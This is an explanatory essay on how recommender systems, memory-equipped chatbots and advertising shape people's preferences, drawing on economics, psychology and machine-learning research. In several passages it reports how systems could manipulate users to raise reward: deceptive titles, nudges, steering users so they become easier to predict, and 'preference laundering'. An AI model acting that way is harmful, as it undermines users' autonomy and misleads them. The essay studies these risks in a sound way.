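# Feedback loops in which people's preferences and learning systems shape each other

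## What the question is and what would count as a difference in kind

Many everyday services adjust to their users. A video site changes its recommendations based on what someone watched that evening, and a chatbot with memory uses what its user typed last month to answer today. The users change too, picking up new tastes and dropping old ones. When the changes on each side feed the changes on the other, people's preferences and the systems that learn from them form a feedback loop. Advertisers, doctors and therapists, with different aims, were deliberately influencing what people want long before such systems existed. It is an open question whether the newer loops differ from those older influences in kind or only in degree, and loose use of the terms makes it harder to answer.

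Suppose a woman, Ruth, sleeps badly and wants to sleep better. Four influences reach her in the same week. A thirty-second television advert, the same for every household watching the channel, shows a couple waking rested on a certain brand of mattress. Her doctor sends her on a six-week course of sleep therapy that follows a printed manual, with the same exercises in the same order for every patient. In the evenings she opens a video feed, where she watches a clip of rain on a tent to the end and skips a lecture on caffeine. By the weekend the feed shows mostly rain. She also uses a chatbot that stores notes on past conversations. On Monday she tells it that she dreads lying awake. On Thursday its first message refers to that conversation, in the soothing tone she had thanked it for.

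Three months later Ruth has changed. She used to want an early night in a dark room. Now she would rather lie in bed with the rain videos and the chatbot until she drops off, and she would pick that even if the dark room were on offer. Any of the four influences might have had a part in this, as might a hard winter at work. (The advert and the therapy are simplified cases. Real advertisers measure their audiences, and real therapists sometimes depart from the manual.)

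### What a preference is

A preference is a lasting disposition to rank or want some options over others. This is close to the usual philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. On the view that it calls mentalist, preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a person's choices may not reflect her preferences. For example, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl and takes nothing. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, though she likes apples just as much in both cases.

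Beliefs are also distinct from preferences. Someone may want fluoride toothpaste only because she believes fluoride prevents cavities, and lose interest once she stops believing it. If the chatbot has convinced Ruth that screens do no harm to sleep, her new bedtime may reflect that new belief while her wish for rest stays the same. A habit is a routine that a cue sets off, whether or not the person would most prefer it. Ruth may reach for her phone at eleven because it is on the bedside table, and stop when she moves the charger to the kitchen.

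Some economists have doubted that preferences change at all. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. If they were right, outside influences could change Ruth's information, prices or income, but never her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to think otherwise. People remember outgrowing childhood pleasures, and it would be odd to call that only a change in their beliefs about those pleasures. Refining one's taste, or restraining an appetite for the sake of one's future self, also makes little sense unless preferences can change.

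What counts as a preference is partly a choice. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) counts any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This includes a passing craving, which the definition above leaves out. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve some further outcome, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict. At midnight Ruth wants one more video, but she also wants to be rested and to be someone who keeps to a plan. Anyone who claims that the feed "changed her preferences" therefore needs to say which layer changed.

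### Why behaviour is a poor guide to preference

A learning system mostly has access to behaviour. Economists have long treated choices as "revealed preferences", and recommender systems, which select items for each user based on that user's past behaviour, rest on much the same assumption. But Ruth's viewing record, which shows her watching until two in the morning, is equally consistent with two explanations. She may prefer videos to sleep, or she may prefer sleep and be bad at acting on that preference. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot establish both what an agent prefers and how rational the agent is, unless the observer adds assumptions about what the agent ought to do.

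The other difficulty is that behaviour helps to form the preferences an observer tries to infer from it. Since 1956, psychologists have studied this by asking people to rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and rate the set again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's liking had changed, because the choice may reveal an existing preference that the first rating had measured badly. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, whose designs removed this artefact. They still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which is modest but hard to dismiss. The effect may also last, since in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* people who had made hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still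 showed the shift two and a half to three years later.

A large experiment with real money found evidence against this. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave people a choice between a target lottery and another that was, at random, plainly better or plainly worse, so chance determined whether anyone who preferred more money to less would take the target. The participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, with no obvious right answer. Those who had taken the target earlier picked it about as often as those who had rejected it. Choosing alone therefore seems not to change preferences, at least for gambles with stated odds. The two findings are compatible, because in the older procedure people have to give up one of several things they like about equally, and the lottery design deliberately removes that sacrifice. Kanwal and Tran report that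 choosing changes preferences most often where the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Ruth's taste in bedtime videos is probably more like that than like a bet with known odds.

Exposure can also shape preferences. People tend to grow fonder of things merely because they have encountered them before, an effect that Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe as robust across many domains. Too much repetition can reduce that fondness again. A feed's ranking determines what Ruth sees repeatedly, so it could shape her taste even if her own clicks did not.

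Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, reviews studies in which equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer produced different orderings of the same options, and describes preferences as often constructed while they are being elicited. But *Values and preferences* points out that if "constructed" means only "sensitive to context", then every preference is constructed and the word stops distinguishing anything. Even when the way a question is asked changes someone's answer, it may not have a lasting effect on the person. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised comparisons and found that questioning people shifted their later health behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations. The effect vanished in the six trials with preregistered protocols. Those trials measured behaviour rather than preference, but they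 give little reason to think that a questionnaire about sleep would substantially change what Ruth wants.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. This makes clicks hard for a learning system to interpret. If Ruth watches a fortieth rain video, that is weak evidence that she always liked rain, because the earlier videos may have influenced her.

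### Learning systems, open loops and closed loops

A learning system is one that changes what it does in response to data about people's behaviour. A system can personalise without learning. *Dynamic Personalization Through Continuous Feedback Loops in Interactive AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between static user profiles, predefined rules, and models that adapt to feedback. If an app sent Ruth a breathing exercise whenever her watch recorded less than six hours of sleep, it would not be learning, because someone wrote that rule beforehand and it would stay the same however badly she slept. Her chatbot does learn, even if its underlying model stays the same, because the notes it stores change its replies to her.

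An influence is open-loop when its course is set in advance and does not respond to the person's reactions. Tomorrow's broadcast will be the same whether or not Ruth buys the mattress. The therapy manual, in its simplified form, is also open-loop, because week four follows week three however week three went. A closed-loop influence changes in response to the measured reactions of the people it affects. The breathing app, the feed and the chatbot are all closed-loop, but only the feed and the chatbot learn. Li and colleagues describe the same cycle in both: the service observes behaviour, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents, and receives another response. A feed mainly selects and orders existing items, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to an objection Ruth has just raised, or ask her a question that draws out more. Li and colleagues' comparison is conceptual, and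 they do not claim that the effects are equally large.

Whether a loop is open or closed does not depend on whether the industry is old or new. *NextAds* (2026) describes personalised video adverts that use closed-loop optimisation to find which creative strategies work best on an individual. If Ruth had seen the mattress in one of those adverts, the advert would be part of a closed loop, like the feed.

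Mutual adaptation also requires the system's behaviour and the person's preferences to each change because of the other, so a closed loop alone is not enough. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the distinction with a recommender whose input data depend on its earlier suggestions. That loop is closed whether or not the suggestions affect anyone's interests. Ruth might click on rain only because it is at the top of the screen, and the feed would fill with rain while her tastes stayed the same. The advert could change her taste without any loop. It is easy to show that a feed responds to clicks, because engineers built it to do so, but hard to show that Ruth's preferences changed and that the feed caused the change.

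### Three meanings of "different in kind"

Two people can agree on every fact about Ruth's four influences and still disagree about whether the influences differ in kind, because "differ in kind" has at least three meanings.

In the structural sense, two forms of influence differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks altogether. One such property might be that Ruth's reactions affect the next message.

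In the threshold meaning, both forms share a property, but enough of it produces a new pattern of outcomes, as steady cooling turns water into ice. A strict philosopher might call this a superficial difference in kind, since a difference of degree explains it. Beach, in *Are Differences-of-Degree Compatible with Set-Theoretical Thinking?*, defines a difference in kind within a measure as one where different values have different causal properties. Ice and water meet that definition, so the difference between them is still more than a matter of amount. For Ruth, the question is whether frequent, closely fitted adjustment leads to outcomes that occasional, rough adjustment never does, such as wants that keep drifting in one direction.

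In the moral meaning, different duties apply: to disclose the influence, say, or to obtain consent, or to watch for harm.

The three kinds of difference can occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a puzzle about indifference with a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the last, up to 999. The first two cups differ structurally because only the second contains sugar, though nobody can taste it. The second and last cups don't differ structurally, since both contain sugar, but only the last tastes sweet. No single cup marks the point where sweetness begins, so a threshold difference can be real without having a sharp boundary. Suppose two customers are each served a copy of the last cup, one who ordered sugar and one who asked for none and believed the waiter's assurance that there was none. Only the second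 customer has been wronged, even though the coffee is identical.

The two tests can also group the influences on Ruth differently. If the structural test is whether an influence responds to her, it groups the feed with the chatbot and the advert with the manual. A test of duties might instead separate the therapy from the other three, because a therapist owes a patient a kind of care that a mattress company does not, whether or not the treatment adapts. Basing duties on a threshold raises a further difficulty. Two systems just either side of the line are nearly alike, so a large jump in duty between them looks arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which is about the separate question of how persons and animals compare, answers a similar worry by allowing only a moderate shift between cases close to the line.

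A change of preference also doesn't settle the moral question by itself. Good advice changes people, and sleep therapy is meant to change Ruth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative but not conclusive evidence of what matters to a person. On that view, the question is whether Ruth's new bedtime serves what she values, and her satisfaction with it may be poor evidence of that. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which prolonged interaction instills a system's objectives in the user, so that the system appears to serve wishes it produced.

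Three properties might set mutual adaptation apart. Individualisation is how closely an influence fits a particular person at a particular time, whereas traditional advertising has to appeal broadly. Speed is how quickly and how often a system updates and acts, compared with how quickly the person can reflect and others can correct it. Reciprocity is two-way causal influence. Herder and Atzenbeck, in *Feedback loops and mutual reinforcement in personalized interaction*, describe it as systems learning about users while users learn about the systems and adapt to them. Reciprocity does not by itself imply equal power or mutual respect.

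## How the loop works, step by step

### One cycle

Ruth opens a video feed. The service has a record of what she has watched, how long she stayed and what she skipped. It uses that record to estimate how likely she is to watch each of thousands of videos, and it puts the most likely ones near the top of her screen. She watches a twenty-minute video of a storm at sea to the end. The service logs this and raises its estimates for similar videos. The sound of the storm will also be a little more familiar to Ruth tomorrow. If she likes it more as a result, both the service's estimates and Ruth's taste will have changed slightly by the time the next cycle starts.

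*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) reduces the interaction to three steps. The system chooses an action, such as which video to recommend. The user then makes a choice, which reveals something about her knowledge and preferences and determines the system's reward. Then the cycle repeats. The analysis covers systems whose reward, a number the system works to increase, depends on what the user does. For example, a feed rewarded for the share of recommendations that people click can raise its score by getting them to click, whereas a program that forecasts rain can't improve its score by changing the weather. Designers choose what the reward measures and, in this account, keep that fixed.

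In Burr and colleagues' simplified model, the system multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose Ruth would click a rain video with probability 0.6 and a mattress review with probability 0.2. If every click is worth 1, the rain video scores 0.6 and the review 0.2, so the system shows her the video. If the mattress company pays enough to make a click on its review worth 4, the review scores 0.8 and the system shows her that instead, although her preferences have not changed. Burr and colleagues warn that technical papers often treat relevance to the user and click rate as one goal, even though the two can differ.

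A system can raise its reward in several ways. It can make Ruth sit through an advert first, which Burr and colleagues count as mild coercion. It can deceive her with a misleading title, or trade with her by offering a video she actually wants in return for her attention. It can also nudge her, which means using her mental shortcuts to influence her without deceiving her or changing her incentives, for example by starting the next video unless she stops it.

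All of these work on one choice at a time. Burr and colleagues also describe longer-lasting "second-order effects", which are changes in the user's beliefs, or in how much she values things, that build up over prolonged use and need not be intended. Only a change in how much she values things would be a preference change in the sense used here. Second-order effects can arise because people also learn by trial and error. Positive feedback could amplify a small effect, as when one enjoyable video leaves her wanting another. Feedback can also be negative. For example, a search engine that answers her question removes her reason to keep searching. Burr and colleagues present second-order effects as possibilities, and they judged the evidence insufficient to settle whether adaptive services cause behavioural addiction.

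The weakest step in the cycle is inference, because clicks are a poor guide to preferences. Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, describe two ways that personalising a service interferes with learning about its users. In the first, a self-reinforcing loop, a service wrongly infers that a user likes only science fiction and shows her nothing else. She can choose only science fiction, so her record seems to confirm the mistake. In the second, the service was right at first, but seeing only science fiction has made her want documentaries, so her profile is out of date.

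Ontañón and Zhu ran into this difficulty with their own exercise app, which chose other people's step counts for users to compare with their own. To measure which comparisons users naturally preferred, they left out competition and other features known to motivate exercise. They suspect this made the app worse at getting people to move.

### Where the system adapts

A service can adapt through its model's weights, a stored profile, or the current conversation. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and all users normally share them. When a company retrains its model on last month's behaviour, everyone's feed may change, but Ruth's clicks have very little effect among those of millions of users. Any loop through the weights therefore runs mostly between the model and its users as a group.

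A stored profile describes one person. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender that updates its description of the user after each response but keeps its description of each item fixed. The notes that Ruth's chatbot keeps work similarly, and they don't change its replies to anyone else.

The chatbot also adapts within a conversation, because it takes the text so far as input. What Ruth wrote two minutes ago affects the next reply even if the service stores nothing, but that influence ends with the conversation unless the service saves something to memory. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) draws a roughly similar distinction for recommenders, between algorithms that track a user's preferences within a single session and those that also use her long-term preferences.

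Mutual adaptation with one particular person is easiest to recognise in the profile, because it lasts long enough to change along with her. Shared weights may change Ruth without changing noticeably because of her. A conversation can go through the loop dozens of times in an evening, but a want that disappears when she closes the window is not a lasting disposition. The profile is also easy to erase. If Ruth deletes her history, the service starts again from nothing, even though she still likes rain.

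### A worked illustration

A small model shows what such a loop can do. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and no data behind them. Let x be a person's taste for cookery videos, from 0 (never picks one) to 1 (always does), and let u be the share of cookery in what she sees. At each step her taste moves a tenth of the way towards her exposure:

new x = x + 0.1(u − x)

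Asha starts at 0.45 and Tom at 0.55. Everything then depends on the rule that sets u.

| Rule for exposure | After 1 step (Asha / Tom) | After 20 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast: u = 0.6 for everyone | 0.465 / 0.555 | 0.582 / 0.594 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Sharpening: u = x²/(x² + (1−x)²) | 0.445 / 0.555 | 0.241 / 0.759 | 0 / 1 |
| Matching: u = x | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
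| Boredom: u = 1 − x | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.499 / 0.501 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The broadcast is an open loop, and it erases the difference between Asha's and Tom's tastes. The other three rules are closed loops, since exposure depends on taste. The sharpening rule exaggerates each person's existing preference. Tom's taste of 0.55 gets him a feed of about 60% cookery, which raises his taste to 0.555, so his next feed has slightly more cookery. Asha's taste moves in the opposite direction. The matching rule gives each of them exactly the mix they already like, so their tastes don't change. Under the boredom rule, people tire of what they like most, the feed gives them more of the rest, and both tastes end up in the middle.

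Two people who began almost alike can therefore end at opposite extremes, which the broadcast in this model could never cause. Whether a closed loop drives people to extremes depends on how strongly the feed exaggerates a lean. If the exponent in the sharpening rule is 1.1 instead of 2, Asha and Tom still drift to the extremes, but more slowly. If it is 0.9, they return to the middle. Halving the 0.1 in the first formula would slow everything down but leave the end points where they are. A small change in the exponent can thus produce a different pattern of outcomes, which is the threshold meaning of a difference in kind. But this threshold lies between two sorts of closed loop, so it doesn't separate closed loops as a class from open ones.

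It would also be easy to miss, because Tom's first step takes him to 0.555 under both the broadcast and the sharpening feed. Someone who watched only that step could not tell which feed he was using.

### What the published models assume

Researchers have built more detailed models of this loop. The results describe what would happen to imaginary users who behave as the researchers assume, and don't establish whether real people complete such loops.

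*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) is among the earliest papers to model this loop. In its model, the system's estimates and the user's interests update each other, and the loop is degenerate if interest moves away from its starting point without limit. In a simple linear version, this happens under some conditions but not others. Kalimeris and colleagues object that the model doesn't specify how a recommender picks items and assumes only that every item keeps coming up. The model also treats items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses a reaction to one rain video to predict the reaction to another.

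In the model built by Kalimeris and colleagues, the system scores each item by how well its features match the user's, and shows high-scoring items more often. The user is then slightly more likely than the system predicted to respond well to an item that scores above zero, and slightly less likely if it scores below zero. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, given enough variety among the items, a user's preferences stay fixed only if the user has no leanings at all. Anyone who starts with a leaning moves further from that neutral point at every step. In their simulations, some with invented items and some with real film and song ratings, the probability of liking an item moved towards 1 or 0. Even when only one item in a thousand was of a problematic kind, a user who began with a taste for such items was shown more and more of them.

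Much of this follows from the assumption about drift. Facebook, where three of the four authors worked, published a plain-language account that says the main assumption is that users are slightly inclined to reinforce their own opinions. If real users drift less, or drift back, the proof doesn't cover them.

The team also tested a remedy on real people. For three weeks, they cut the scores of borderline-nudity videos to a tenth for about 37,000 users who had been seeing many of them, and compared these users with a control group of the same size. The treated users saw fewer such videos and interacted with content up to 2% more overall. The experiment measured exposure and engagement, so it can't show that the feed had changed anyone's preferences.

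In the worked illustration, the exaggeration comes from the feed. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) places it in the person instead. An item she likes pulls her taste towards it, and an item she dislikes pushes her taste away, each in proportion to the strength of her feeling. If a service keeps showing her something she mildly likes, her taste eventually aligns with it completely. If it keeps showing her something she mildly dislikes, her taste becomes the opposite of it. Pleasing her is almost trivial, because the service only has to find one thing she likes a little and keep showing it.

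Dean and Morgenstern took this model of the user from earlier work on mass media, in which everyone sees the same content and the population still splits into two poles. The broadcast in the table brought Asha and Tom together only because both moved towards whatever they saw. If people move away from content they dislike, one broadcast can send people with similar preferences to opposite poles, with no feedback to the broadcaster. An end point that depends on the starting point is therefore not enough to distinguish a closed loop from a broadcast.

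Personalised recommendation has a different result in Dean and Morgenstern's model. People's tastes gather around whichever available item is nearest, and the variety among them disappears, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They also found that recommending a random mix of items can keep preferences roughly where they were, because the items' pulls balance. For example, someone whose taste is midway between rain and jazz stays about there if the feed picks between the two at random. Showing only the closest item doesn't work, because even that item pulls the person towards it. The random mix requires a varied catalogue, good knowledge of where the person started, and a person who becomes less impressionable over time.

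Unlike the users in these models, those in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) can refuse what the feed recommends. Opinions run from −1 to 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest one and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, she moves back towards her original opinion. Suppose she starts at −1 and the platform keeps recommending items at +1. With the weights from the paper's simulations, a user who always clicks settles at 0.375, short of +1 because her original opinion still has some weight. A user who clicks less and less returns to −1. A user who cuts back only when she notices that she has drifted too far can keep using the platform and stay near her original opinion.

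The recovery is encouraging, but it follows partly from the model's assumption that life outside the platform restores a person's original opinion. The proofs also assume that the platform repeats the same recommendation forever, so they describe an open loop in which an alert user adapts but the platform doesn't. Some simulations use a platform that repeats whatever has earned it the most and tries something random every 18 steps. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave platforms that adjust to shifts in opinion for later work.

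A platform also can't always shape a user's tastes as it wants. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a user who picks from a menu and whose tastes depend on her past picks. She may never develop some patterns of taste, whatever menus the platform offers, for instance because she strongly dislikes the most profitable content. Other patterns are hard to undo. Agarwal and Brown take this as a reason for platforms to keep their menus varied even in their own interest, because a user who has settled into one narrow kind of content may be difficult to interest in anything else.

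### Predictions that change what they predict

A feed could affect Ruth even if its only goal were to predict her accurately. Researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, it sends drivers there, and the added traffic helps make the prediction wrong.

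A forecast can be accurate even when it affects what people do. Suppose a site forecasts that a share p of its visitors will watch a video, and the share who then watch is 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.4 comes true. If the site starts with a forecast of 0.8, the result is 0.6. If it retrains on that result and forecasts 0.6, the next result is 0.5, and further retraining brings the forecast closer to 0.4. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this cycle in general terms, as fitting a model and then a shift in the data once the model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model, including that the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions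 affect people, and that such predictions are often undesirable.

One reason to worry is that a system can become accurate in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they are, while steering changes people so that the model predicts them better. When Tom is at 0.55, the best guess about whether he will pick a cookery video is wrong 45% of the time. Once the sharpening feed has moved him to 0.95, it is wrong only 5% of the time. The company's accuracy figures would improve, but they wouldn't show that Tom had changed. Influence can also be the purpose of a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it.

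This framework doesn't fully describe lasting preferences. In its standard form, deploying a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what the company deployed before, but Ruth's tastes depend on what she watched last month.

Steering can also happen without anyone designing it. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a common type of recommender that treats each user's tastes as fixed, in a model where those tastes shift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what its users like. But the more it repeats what has already worked instead of trying other things, the more it can polarise their preferences.

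## Mass advertising as a comparison

Ruth's reactions could not change the television advert for the mattress, but the company wanted to know whether the advert worked, and the answer would affect what it broadcast the following year. So each broadcast is open-loop, but a series of campaigns can form a closed loop.

In both mass advertising and a video feed, a company tries to influence what people want, measures the response and adjusts. But the advertiser adjusts the campaign for the whole audience, and for most of the industry's history the results took weeks or months to come in.

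### Feedback before the internet

Early in the twentieth century, mail-order companies printed a different code, or key, on the coupon in each newspaper. They used the codes to count the replies to each advert, then dropped the weaker adverts. Claude Hopkins, an American copywriter, recommended this method in *Scientific Advertising* (1923). Each reply helped decide which adverts thousands of people would see the next month, but it had no special effect on what the reader who sent it saw.

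Television advertisers got slower feedback. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) describes how the ratings company Nielsen measured American audiences between 2010 and 2014. In the 25 largest markets, devices recorded what households watched. Elsewhere, households filled in diaries, and only in February, May, July and November. Advertisers bought as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance. The smallest area they could buy was a television market, which usually covers many counties, so they could not replace an advert in just one town.

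Mass advertising came closest to treating people individually in split-cable tests. In a few American test markets in the 1980s, researchers could send different adverts to different households and compare what those households bought. But they assigned the adverts at random, and companies used the results to plan the whole campaign. If a family ignored an advert and bought a rival's soap, that purchase did not change which advert the family saw next.

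### The dependence effect

Economists were arguing about loops between companies and their customers long before anyone built a recommender. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of the book *The Affluent Society*, gave the best-known version. The argument has four steps:

1. The case for producing more goods rests on how urgently people want them.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. It cannot be urgent if someone had to contrive it, least of all through the process that then satisfies it.
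3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of its wants. People come to want what their neighbours have, and companies create further wants through advertising.
4. The urgency of those wants therefore cannot justify the production, and people may be no better off at a higher level of output than at a lower one.

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1998) compares anyone who praises production for meeting wants that it creates to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning. This is a feedback loop, though it runs through a whole economy and requires no data about any particular person. Galbraith points out that a hungry man needs nobody to tell him that he wants food. He also cites the economist James Duesenberry, who thought that the desire for superior goods could drive spending more strongly than the needs those goods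 are supposed to meet. Galbraith did not claim that this was true of all goods.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He accepts much of the third step, suggesting that our innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he rejects the second step. He argues that nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, yet it would be absurd to conclude that literature has little value. Schools teach children to like poetry, and a pupil's pleasure in a poem is no less important because a teacher encouraged it.

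The literature example refutes the second step as Galbraith worded it, because a want can be both taught and important. Another of his examples withstands the reply. A humanitarian raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The doctor deserves no credit for meeting a need he caused, even though the need is urgent, so the example does not depend on manufactured wants being trivial. Likewise, a company cannot prove that it benefits people just by satisfying wants it created. This is an early form of the worry that a recommender can change the standard by which its success is judged. Defending the literature teacher therefore requires a further claim, such as that reading makes life richer.

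Hayek's other objection is that no producer can "determine" what people want. Every producer tries to influence consumers, but its success also depends on its rivals and on many other influences, including the example of other consumers. Hayek concedes that if a producer could determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. Part of the dispute is therefore the factual question of how far a single advertiser can influence what people want.

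### How strongly television adverts affect sales

Shapiro and colleagues estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 established brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, using weekly sales from 12,671 American stores between 2010 and 2014. Companies tend to advertise most where and when they already expect to sell most, so a simple comparison would count sales that would have happened anyway as effects of the adverts. The researchers instead relied on chance differences in how companies buy airtime. For example, a slot might be sold out in one city that week, or cheap in another, for reasons unrelated to demand for the product. After removing stable differences between stores, seasonal patterns and national trends, they treated the remaining variation in advertising as close to random. As a check, they compared counties on either side of a border between two television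 markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising, and this method gave nearly identical results.

Shapiro and colleagues measured the effect of advertising as an elasticity, the percentage change in both immediate and later sales that follows from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Split-cable experiments in the 1980s had found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products, and reviews of published studies had put the elasticity above 0.15. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier figures were too high because journals prefer to publish positive findings.

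Most of the brands appeared to be wasting money on advertising. If manufacturers kept 30% of the retail price as profit before advertising costs, the adverts in a typical week lost money for 88% of brands. The full schedule was more profitable than not advertising at all for about a third of brands, but this estimate is much less certain than the first. For 58% of brands, the data were consistent with either a profit or a loss from the full schedule.

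These results favour Hayek on the question of control, because a company whose adverts barely change its sales is not determining what its customers want. They are weaker evidence against Galbraith's larger claim. He was especially concerned with new products, which the study leaves out, and comparing somewhat more advertising with somewhat less cannot show what a lifetime of adverts for everything does to people's wants. A leading competitor's adverts also had, on average, almost no effect on a brand's sales. This bears on Galbraith's claim because a rival's adverts should have raised the brand's sales if adverts mainly awakened a want for soft drinks in general. But the effects varied widely between brands, and new interest in the product may have offset the loss of customers to the rival.

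Sales, like clicks, are only a rough guide to preferences, because an advert can sell a drink just by reminding someone that it exists.

The losses also show how poor the feedback was. Companies had the same commercial data as the researchers and still kept buying unprofitable adverts. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may have feared that revealing unprofitable campaigns would hurt their careers, had too much faith in advertising to begin with, or relied on analyses that confused the results of targeting with the effects of the adverts. Without knowing whether their adverts work, advertisers can't use them to steer people with much precision.

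### Adverts chosen by auction

Online auctions let advertisers adjust their bids for each viewing of an advert. When someone opens a web page with space for an advert, software offers that single viewing for sale while the page loads. Like the feed in the earlier example, each bidder's software multiplies the chance of a click by what a click is worth. It then bids based on the result, and the winning advert appears within a fraction of a second.

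Suppose a click from Ruth is worth £2 to a mattress company, and its software estimates a 1% chance that she will click. The company bids 2p. An airline values a click at £1 and estimates a 3% chance, so it bids 3p and wins. Ruth then reads two mattress reviews. The mattress company's estimate rises to 4%, so it bids 8p and she starts seeing its adverts. The figures are invented, and real auctions have more complicated rules. Ruth's behaviour has changed her next advert within minutes, which was not possible with coupons or diaries.

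The winning advert might be the same thirty-second film that ran on television, in which case only the choice of who sees it is individual. That choice can be made in different ways. An advert shown to every reader of an article on insomnia depends only on the page. A fixed rule might show mattress adverts for a month to anyone who has looked at a mattress, which closes the loop without any learning, like the breathing app. Other software updates its estimates with every click. A single web page can carry all three kinds of advert, so "online advertising" is too broad a category to contrast with mass advertising.

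Faster feedback doesn't guarantee that a company knows whether its advertising works. The company can count clicks instantly and still not know whether the people who clicked would have bought the product anyway. Shapiro and colleagues cite research that found ineffective advertising in digital markets as well.

### Adverts in chatbots

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the adverts were available in 89 countries.

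OpenAI's engineers described the system in a post that month, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries based on what the user might want to buy. The system uses these to retrieve adverts, then filters and scores them and enters the best in an auction. It can also show no adverts. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might search for shoes suitable for hiking, although the user never connected the two topics. The orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says that adverts don't influence those answers.

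If personalisation is on, the orchestrator also uses information from past conversations, except what OpenAI classes as sensitive. Reports differ on whether personalisation is on by default. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a prompt asking users to opt in, whereas Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* describes it as on unless users switch it off. Users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area don't get personalised adverts at first.

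The personalisation setting determines whether a person's responses to adverts affect which ones they see later. With personalisation off, Ruth's question about mattresses could bring up a mattress advert, chosen from the topic, her general location and her type of device. If she taps it, her tap is added to the totals used to measure the advert's performance, much like a coupon sent in by post. With personalisation on, the adverts she has interacted with also influence which ones she sees later. Her Monday conversation about dreading the night should bring up no adverts, because OpenAI says it keeps them out of conversations about a user's own health or mental health. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that OpenAI enforces this with trained models because ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute.

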